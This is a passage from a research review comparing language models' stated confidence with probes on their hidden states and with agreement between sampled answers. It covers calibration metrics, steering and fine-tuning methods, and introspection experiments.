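|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, maths | 23% | 65% | 99% |
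| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common misconceptions | 53% | 60% | 64% |

A direction taken from the base version of Llama also worked on the instruction-tuned version, moving its average stated confidence between 11% and 96%, so instruction training had not removed the direction. The absolute numbers are less reliable, since Llama's average without steering was 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another, on the same set of exam questions.

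Miao and Ungar then combined the two signals. For each maths problem, they used the probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then chose the push that would, on average, make the model's rating match that estimate. The ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They therefore describe overconfidence as a readout failure. However, they had trained the probe on marked attempts and supplied the link between its estimate and the rating themselves. The experiment shows that the rating can be made to follow the estimate, but anyone with the probe could report the estimate directly.

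### Circuits that raise confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce an inflated number. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions and one set of multiple-choice exam questions. To measure the model's leaning before it printed a number, they used

leaning = (average score of high numbers) − (average score of low numbers)

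where the high numbers run from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. They took questions that the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and measured the leaning again. For many questions it fell sharply, so that the model was less confident in the right answer than it had been in its own wrong one. The researchers used these questions to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

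In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of the leaning. On the factual questions, cutting the 3,000 most important connections removed 74% to 79% of the leaning in both models. The most important parts were mainly in the middle and later layers, and most of the top ten were the same across sets of questions.

A control experiment changes the interpretation of this circuit, showing that it raises confidence in what the model itself has said and that correctness makes little difference. When Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", the researchers replaced this answer with the correct "politician", the reworded "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest", and the unrelated "board game". Across the questions tested, these four kinds of replacement lowered the leaning by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively.

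This holds for the questions selected, those where the correct answer lowered confidence. On other questions, the correct answer raised it, and none of the ten most important parts were the same as for the selected questions. Zhao and colleagues say that their circuit is only part of the system that estimates confidence. Their result is therefore compatible with a finding by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), also described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, that a model computes its confidence while it answers, stores it in the hidden states next to the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The stored values explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. A strong general bias towards high numbers could hide such a signal without removing it.

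Zhao and colleagues tried two interventions on the ten most important parts of each model. One, ablation, replaced each part's output with an average taken from runs with the corrected answers. The other, steering, subtracted part of the difference between the original and corrected runs. They compared the resulting ECE with Platt scaling, which leaves the model alone and fits a curve from its stated confidence to its accuracy:

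| Model and questions | Before | Ablation | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, obscure facts | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Qwen, search queries | 0.555 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Llama, exam questions | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Llama, search queries | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |

Platt scaling, which used marked answers to half the questions, did best in every row. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat it, and the drop in ECE supports their claim that these parts inflate confidence. But they report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the edited models became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Giving every question the same average output could push a model towards one moderate confidence level for every question. Model A in the first section's example did that and had an ECE of zero.

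### Knowing and saying that a problem has no solution

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied a simpler report, whether the model says that a maths problem can't be solved. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. One altered problem was to count the licence plates with two different letters followed by two different digits, but it also required the letters to be the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1170.

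Two linear probes read the hidden states while the models wrote their solutions. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable in its text. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe correctly predicted that the problem was unsolvable, while the verbalization probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable. Across seven models, AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probe and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probe. The verbalization probe's task is probably easier because much of the text is already written when the probe reads the hidden state.

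The two directions were distinct but not perpendicular, with cosines from 0.26 to 0.65. This overlap doesn't contradict Miao and Ungar, because these probes read the same runs and models are more likely to call a problem unsolvable when it is.

Prompts mostly changed what the models said. When the prompt told Gemma 4 31B that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe changed its verdict in 55% of cases, and only the knowledge probe did in 8%. This pattern did not hold for Llama with a milder prompt that merely permitted the answer "unsolvable", where the figures were 19% and 18%.

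Xiros and colleagues also tried to make the models say when they couldn't solve a problem by adding the two directions to their hidden states. In Qwen3-4B, strong pushes along the verbalization direction, alone or combined with the knowledge direction, raised the rate at which the model gave up on problems it could solve from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Applying the push only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of this damage and kept most of the benefit. In Gemma and Llama, the same pushes changed the probe readings but not the answers. The probes detected information about solvability in those two models, but there is no evidence that this information controls whether they decline to answer.

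### Training a better report

Training can reward accurate confidence directly. *ConfTuner* (Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of several methods based on the Brier score, which penalises a stated confidence c by (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c = p. At p = 0.6, saying 100% costs 0.40 on average and saying 60% costs 0.24. Exaggeration therefore doesn't pay. But a model that can't tell its easy questions from its hard ones will do best by giving its overall accuracy every time, as model A did.

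*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried a different target with Gemma 3 4B. The researcher filed the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the results. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer with that confidence. The plan limited training to the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

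| Version of the model | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Trained as planned | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Trained on all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% |

The planned version failed, and the study should have stopped there under the rules set in advance. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence, so the model learned to output 95%. The researcher then dropped the filter, which produced the results in the last row. A version trained on shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

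The paper stresses that the successful version is exploratory. The model learned only a crude way to express confidence, stating either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right on 22% of the questions where it said 5% and 77% of those where it said 95%, so it was still overconfident at the high end and had become underconfident at the low end. On exam questions it had not trained on, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

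The training targets count correct answers, not matching ones, although the paper describes the training signal as self-consistency and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for it. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times agrees with itself perfectly but would still get a target of 5%. The method therefore needs an answer key during training, and it teaches the model which questions it tends to get wrong. This is similar to what models learn when trained to predict P(IK), except that here the model states the result in words.

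### Do models have access to their own states?

A model could learn to state useful confidence in this way without observing anything about itself. It might learn only that questions about obscure people are hard. Researchers studying introspection ask whether models can also observe their own internal states.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a test called concept injection. Researchers take a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, and add it to a model's hidden states while asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. The prompt doesn't mention bread, so if the model reports an injected thought and names it, the report must depend on the changed hidden states in some way.

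Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports that Claude Opus noticed the injection about one time in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, which is far below the detection rate of about 20%. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and found it strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

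It is less clear what the model detects. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every injected trial was also unusual, so a model that only detected something odd would have scored just as well. They added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without editing its hidden states. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. This weakens Lindsey's interpretation but doesn't refute it, because he tested different models, which outsiders can't modify.

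An injection could also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by asking unrelated factual questions during an injection, and argues that open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) describes a model whose reports left out information present in its hidden states. The model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, denied that a concept had been injected earlier in the context. But when the researchers converted its intermediate hidden states into token scores, they found clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The signal also carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected,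 which a general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't explain.

*Latent introspection and other open source introspection* reports that vague, inaccurate and even poetic descriptions in the prompt raised the signal by similar amounts. So the model probably wasn't using them to work out where to look. The prompts may instead have led it to say yes on less evidence.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026), Shiller reviews a year of these results after repeating the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller examines how far models deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, and whether the data can be explained without introspection. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that explanations without introspection account for much of the apparent introspection. Definitive conclusions aren't yet possible, partly because only the companies can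 test the most promising models directly. Shiller argues that researchers with that access now need to show that their models are different. That seems fair, although these explanations could fit open models without fitting Claude.

A different kind of test also provides evidence on the other side. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) benchmarks how well models predict their own behaviour and concludes that frontier models have privileged access to it, meaning access that an outside observer lacks.

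The important comparison for a model's confidence reports is with an outside observer's estimates. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose a model's stated confidence identifies its errors with an AUROC of 0.75. If a second model of the same size can do equally well by reading the question and answer, the first model's report may be useful, but it doesn't show that the model has special access to its internal states.

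Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison. In an earlier experiment, models had to rate how strongly a fact they knew competed with a contradictory claim in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome". They chose from three answers and were right 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later computation, scored 50% to 57%.

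Concept injection bears on stated confidence less directly. A model could notice a large artificial change without being able to read an ordinary signal about whether its answer is right, or the reverse. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can report only a small part of its internal information. If the accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found usually lies outside that part, a model could have the signal and still be unable to state it. Nobody has shown that the signal usually lies outside it, and testing this would require changing the signal itself and checking whether the model's stated confidence changes too.

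## Are internal readings more reliable than stated confidence?

Miao and Ungar found that a model's stated confidence largely follows a different internal signal from the one that tracks its accuracy, so a probe might predict accuracy better than the model's own report. Several groups have tested this by scoring both on the same answers. The outcome depends on whether they measure calibration or discrimination, and on whether they correct the stated confidence using graded answers, because training the probe already uses such answers.

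### A forecaster and its probe

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. One question, for example, asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing. The prompt usually includes five news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and the probability that it is right.

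The researchers trained pooled probes to predict whether the answer would turn out right. These probes combine the hidden states of all the tokens up to some point, whereas most probes described so far read the hidden state of a single token. The simplest kind averages the hidden states, and an attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights. A covariance probe measures which features tend to be large on the same tokens. Attention probes ranked the forecasts well but were overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and were better calibrated, so the researchers used one at layer 21 of 36, reading up to the end of the model's reasoning.

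They compared this probe with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.093 | 0.758 |
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |

The probe halved the calibration error but was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones. The model's stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts it put at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

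If we read every 93% as 70% and every 75% as 44%, the calibration error at those two levels disappears, but the forecasts stay in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change. The probe's advantage is therefore in the scale of its numbers, and anyone with enough graded forecasts could get much of it by relabelling the model's own numbers.

The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on news unlike the training questions, but its advantage shrank. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports news, against 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera news, against 0.178. Stated confidence also ranked the Al Jazeera forecasts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587.

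Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two general-purpose models, training only the probes:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Here the probes also seem to rank better, but the written reasoning sometimes contained a draft answer or probability, which could have helped the probes. Without those cases, their lead in AUROC was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with an interval clearly above zero.

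### Removing an article from the prompt

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the model's written reasoning shows which evidence drove a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from 354 prompts, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts. For each pair they measured how much the stated probability and the text of the reasoning changed, allowing for variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

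Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 pairs, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have between runs of the same prompt.

The researchers then measured how far the output of an attention probe at layer 20 moved. This movement correlated with the change in the forecast at 0.565. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.215 because it also covers 489 cases in which the researchers added a fake article instead of removing a real one. The model adopted the fake evidence and openly cited it on 81% of those questions, so these cases may be easier to track.

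The 107 pairs with unchanged reasoning are a cleaner test. The probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance. But it moved less in these pairs than in others where the forecast changed by the same amount (0.065 versus 0.088).

These results are good evidence that the written reasoning leaves out influences that the hidden states reflect. They don't show that the probe is more reliable than stated confidence, because the test judges the probe by how well it matches the stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which seems too strong. Failing to mention an article isn't a lie in the sense used here, which requires the model to represent its statement as false.

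The reasoning may be a poor guide partly because the model has mostly settled on its forecast before the reasoning starts. When a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster had to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, and its stated confidence with and without reasoning correlated at 0.90. In the smaller model, probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

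### Giving both signals the same labels

The forecasting probe had an advantage over the stated confidence. Training penalises a probe's output p by −log p when an answer turns out right and by −log(1 − p) when it turns out wrong. Over many similar answers, the average penalty is lowest when p equals the share that are right, so training pushes the probe towards calibration. The forecaster had also learned from outcomes, through reinforcement learning on the same training questions, but nobody corrected its stated confidence afterwards. For the forecasts, Sarfati and colleagues compare raw probe outputs with raw stated confidence and report no recalibrated stated confidence.

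The researchers also scored every combination of 36 layers, three kinds of pooling and seven reading points, and apparently picked the best using the test questions, which favours the probe a little. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because they chose the GLM probes using separate questions and still found a large gap in calibration.

The usual correction for stated confidence is Platt scaling, which turns a stated probability p into

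new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b)))

where researchers choose a and b to fit graded answers. If a is positive, a higher stated confidence always gives a higher corrected one, so the ranking stays the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive a in all 22 combinations of model and task that it covers.

The correction can be large. Zhao and colleagues removed most of the calibration error this way in the tests described earlier. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102 and barely changed how well they ranked outcomes.

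Platt scaling might not suit the forecaster. A curve that lowers 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would also lower 30% to about 16%, although the model's low numbers were already close to correct. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a series of steps that can rise or stay level but never fall, so it could correct the high numbers without changing the low ones.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, provide the fairest comparison, because they used graded answers to the same trivia questions both to train a probe and to recalibrate stated confidence. The probe reads the hidden state just after the model finishes reasoning and before it writes its answer. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on new trivia questions and, without refitting anything, on three other sets of factual questions:

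| Questions | Measure | Stated | Stated, after isotonic regression | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | ECE | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Trivia | AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| Trivia | Brier score | 0.184 | 0.128 | 0.081 |
| Other factual sets, average | ECE | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.056 |
| Other factual sets, average | AUROC | 0.715 | 0.714 | 0.814 |
| Other factual sets, average | Brier score | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.117 |

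On trivia, recalibrating stated confidence removes the whole gap in ECE between it and the probe. The probe still ranks answers much better, and no rescaling of stated confidence could match its ranking. So the forecasting result, where the two signals ranked equally well, doesn't hold for every model and task.

Recalibration helps on the other sets but leaves a large error. The model got 73% of the trivia questions right but only 26% of the others, so a correction learned from trivia leaves the stated confidence far too high. The probe's outputs fell along with accuracy. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model failed to give a usable number for some answers, including 28% of those in one set.

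Probes don't always stay calibrated on new material. Xi and colleagues found that their probe still ranked answers to maths problems well, but its outputs no longer matched the share of right answers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes tested on medical questions also ranked statements well, but their expected calibration error averaged 0.341, which Platt scaling lowered to 0.135. So a probe can need recalibration as much as stated confidence does.

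In a separate experiment on competition maths, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a version of Qwen3-8B that had been trained to give calibrated confidence. After this recalibration, which used isotonic regression, stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). But the probe was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next-best signal, which came from token probabilities.

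Tests on safety-related judgements, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task, gave a similar split. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, applied Platt scaling to several confidence signals:

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
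| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |

After scaling, stated confidence goes from the highest ECE of the three to the lowest, while the probe keeps the best Brier score. Shi and colleagues warn that an ECE pooled over several datasets after scaling mostly measures the fit of the scaling. In a related check, scaling reduced the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual datasets, which is what someone using the signal on one kind of task would face, stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

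### Reliability and resolution

As model A in the first section showed, a signal can have a low ECE while carrying very little information. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, doesn't reward such a signal in the same way. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts, showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

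To calculate them, we sort the forecasts into groups with similar confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and the share of its forecasts that come true. Despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, which is the share of all forecasts that come true. A high value is good. Both averages weight groups by size. Uncertainty is q(1 − q), where q is the base rate, and it depends only on the questions.

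Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives a 60% chance on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. B gives a 10% chance on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6 of them. Forecaster C divides the days into the same two groups as B but gives 80% for the first group and 20% for the second.

| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
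|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

A has a perfect ECE, and C has the worst of the three. But unlike A's forecasts, C's help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. C also has a better Brier score than A, even though its probabilities are exaggerated.

Recalibration can turn a model into something like forecaster A. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that Platt scaling and a related method often cut a version of ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03. The methods did this largely by compressing the scores into a narrow range near the base rate, and the Brier scores remained high.

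Xi and colleagues' probe, by contrast, did better on both parts. On trivia, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a reliability of 0.052 (lower is better) and a resolution of 0.059 (higher is better), compared with 0.001 and 0.116 for the probe. On the hardest set, where the model was right only about 7% of the time, resolution was 0.001 for stated confidence and 0.004 for the probe. The probe had a respectable ECE of 0.075 on that set, even though it could barely identify the right answers.

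### An audit of three signals

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, probes and sampling agreement in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fixed their main hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They tested each model on 500 questions from each of six sets, three of factual questions and three of maths problems.

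The researchers asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, the score was one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Formats that measure the same underlying confidence should rank the questions similarly, so the researchers required rank correlations of at least 0.60.

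| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Part of the reason is that the stated numbers hardly varied. They were 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, which leaves little variation for another format to correlate with. Even so, the models did not act consistently with their stated confidence. Under these scoring rules, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds likely to be right, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a number of at least 90.

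To compare the signals, the researchers used the labels, converted to fixed probabilities. They calibrated every signal separately for each combination of model and question set, including stated confidence, which was not calibrated in the forecasting comparison. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly.

| Signal | ECE (15 groups) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
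|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The ranking by ECE is the exact reverse of the ranking by Brier score. After calibration, stated confidence almost never exceeded 50%, so it behaved much like forecaster A. Always giving the base rate would have produced a Brier score of about 0.202, and stated confidence improved on that by only 0.031. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. With ten answers per question, its values were rather coarse and extreme, which Ghosh and colleagues think may explain its higher ECE.

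Even the resolution of stated confidence may overstate how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on one question set and 50% of the time on another of equal size, and a signal carries no information about individual questions. If the signal were calibrated separately for each set, it would output 10% throughout the first and 50% throughout the second. Its pooled resolution would be 0.04, which is higher than that of stated confidence. However, all three signals were calibrated in the same way, so differences in difficulty between question sets don't easily explain why the other two did better.

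Unlike the other probes, the one in this audit was trained to predict whether the model's ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning, not whether an answer would be correct. Ghosh and colleagues' probe read only the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It estimates sampling agreement and takes less computation than sampling, so it's unsurprising that it did slightly worse than the agreement itself. This result doesn't show that sampling would beat a probe trained on correctness. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a probe trained this way had a lower Brier score than sampling.

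The audit also compared the probe with a classifier trained on weighted word counts from the question, without using the language model. Many probe studies leave out this simple check. At the earliest layer where the probe became informative, it failed to beat the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. In the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, for example, the early probe had an AUROC of 0.697 on questions about obscure subjects, compared with 0.788 for the classifier.

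An early-layer probe may therefore detect that a question resembles those the model answers inconsistently, which requires no access to what the model knows. Probes on deeper layers beat the word counts, reaching an AUROC of 0.863 in the same example. But the researchers kept only combinations in which some layer beat the word counts, so this was true of all 24 by design.

### What agreement between samples misses

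Sampling agreement needs no access to a model's internals, which makes it the strongest alternative to a probe for people who use closed models. Its main weakness is that it misses mistakes the model makes every time. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B transcripts of AI agents and asked whether the agents had behaved suspiciously. The model gave the same verdict in all five samples on 62% of the transcripts, and agreement predicted its errors with an AUROC of only 0.560.

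Probes have trouble with such mistakes too. Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer all four times, the probe still gave that answer an average 67% chance of being right.

The share of matching answers also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, so it isn't a probability in itself. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest, agreement among the forecaster's answers fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy fell only from about 37% to 33%. Anyone who uses agreement as a confidence score has to calibrate it for the temperature in use.

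A good probe also doesn't necessarily help to choose between answers. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each trivia question and picked the one with the highest probe score. This was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 when separating right from wrong answers to the same question. On every question set, the AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower for this than for ranking all the answers together. The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't.

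*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined sampling with stated confidence in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano. A majority vote over 16 answers was right 73.1% of the time. When each vote counted in proportion to the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose to 78.3%. The prompt for the plain majority vote didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain may come from the different prompt.

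### When "internal" means output probabilities

The main part of Zhang and colleagues' work covers 30 models and ten tasks. The researchers use "internal confidence" to mean something closer to the output than the hidden states their title suggests. For tasks with fixed options, it is the probability the model gives to its chosen option. For open questions, it is semantic entropy, which measures how widely five sampled answers spread over different meanings.

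On tasks with fixed options, stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option had an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions. Averages over whole tasks and models correlated at 0.483, which could make the two measures seem to agree more than they do. Instruction-tuned models also had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence than base models (0.287 against 0.191).

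Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the probabilities of the answer options.

The weak correlation shows that the two signals differ, but not which is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that option probabilities can be badly calibrated too. In the larger instruction-tuned models these probabilities were often close to 100%, and two signals that barely vary can't correlate strongly. The result isn't direct evidence about probes, since a hidden state may contain information that the output probabilities lack.

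### Closing the gap by training

Fine-tuning can narrow the gap between a probe and stated confidence. Xi and colleagues used their probe to score answers written by Qwen3-14B, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers. On the three factual sets outside the training data, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. ConfTuner, the Brier-score method described earlier, gave an ECE of 0.125 and a higher AUROC of 0.815, about the same as the probe's.

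Labels based on how often the model had answered each question correctly were more accurate than the probe's scores, but training on them produced a worse ECE of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily learn to report differences that its hidden states already encode. This kind of training requires hidden states and graded answers, but people using the trained model need neither.

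### Which signal wins, and at what cost

Besides access to hidden states, the probes in most of these studies needed thousands of graded answers. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

| Measure | Best signal | Evidence | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, with stated confidence uncorrected | Probe | 0.044 against 0.093 on forecasts (Sarfati and colleagues); 0.015 against 0.178 on trivia (Xi and colleagues) | Hidden states and graded answers |
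| ECE, after correction on similar questions | Stated confidence and probe about equal | 0.013 and 0.015 on trivia (Xi and colleagues) | Graded answers; the probe also needs hidden states |
| ECE, after correction on different questions | Depends on the subject | Probe 0.056 against 0.274 on factual questions (Xi and colleagues); stated 0.125 against 0.143 on maths (Sarfati and colleagues) | Graded answers; the probe also needs hidden states |
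| AUROC | Probe, or a tie | 0.948 against 0.825 on trivia (Xi and colleagues); 0.756 against 0.758 on forecasts (Sarfati and colleagues) | Hidden states and graded answers |
| Resolution | Sampling agreement, against a probe trained on consistency | 0.064, against 0.052 for the probe and 0.032 stated (Ghosh and colleagues) | About ten times the computation |
| Brier score, after correction | Sampling agreement or probe, depending on the probe's training | Sampling 0.147 against 0.152 for a consistency probe (Ghosh and colleagues); correctness probe 0.184 against 0.197 for sampling (Shi and colleagues) | Extra samples, or hidden states and graded answers |
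| Choosing among answers to one question | Probe and majority vote about equal | 77.8% and 77.1% right on trivia (Xi and colleagues) | 32 answers per question |

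## How much hidden knowledge already shows in the output probabilities?

Much of the claim that models know more than they say comes from two papers. Both compared their probes with the model's output probabilities as well as with its answers.

### Reading the words that carry the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was right, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and questions from ten datasets. The probes used the model's activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, while earlier probes usually used the last token. On trivia questions, this change raised the probe's AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85.

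The researchers compared the probes with a dozen scores computed from token probabilities, such as the probability of the least likely token in the answer, and with P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

| Model and questions | Best token score | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
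| Mistral-7B-Instruct, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B base, trivia | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B base, trivia | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The pronoun questions ask which of two people "he" or "she" refers to, in sentences that may go against gender stereotypes. The probe had a large lead on these questions, but none on trivia in the two base models. It had also learned from up to 10,000 marked answers to the same kind of question, while the token scores used none. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat the best token score. Much of the probe's lead therefore seems to depend on marked examples of the task.

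Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, the probe's choice was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the most common answer and 63% for the model's ordinary answer. One of the largest gains came on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once. On these, the probe's choice was right 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary answer. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe picked the correct answer, Blaenavon.

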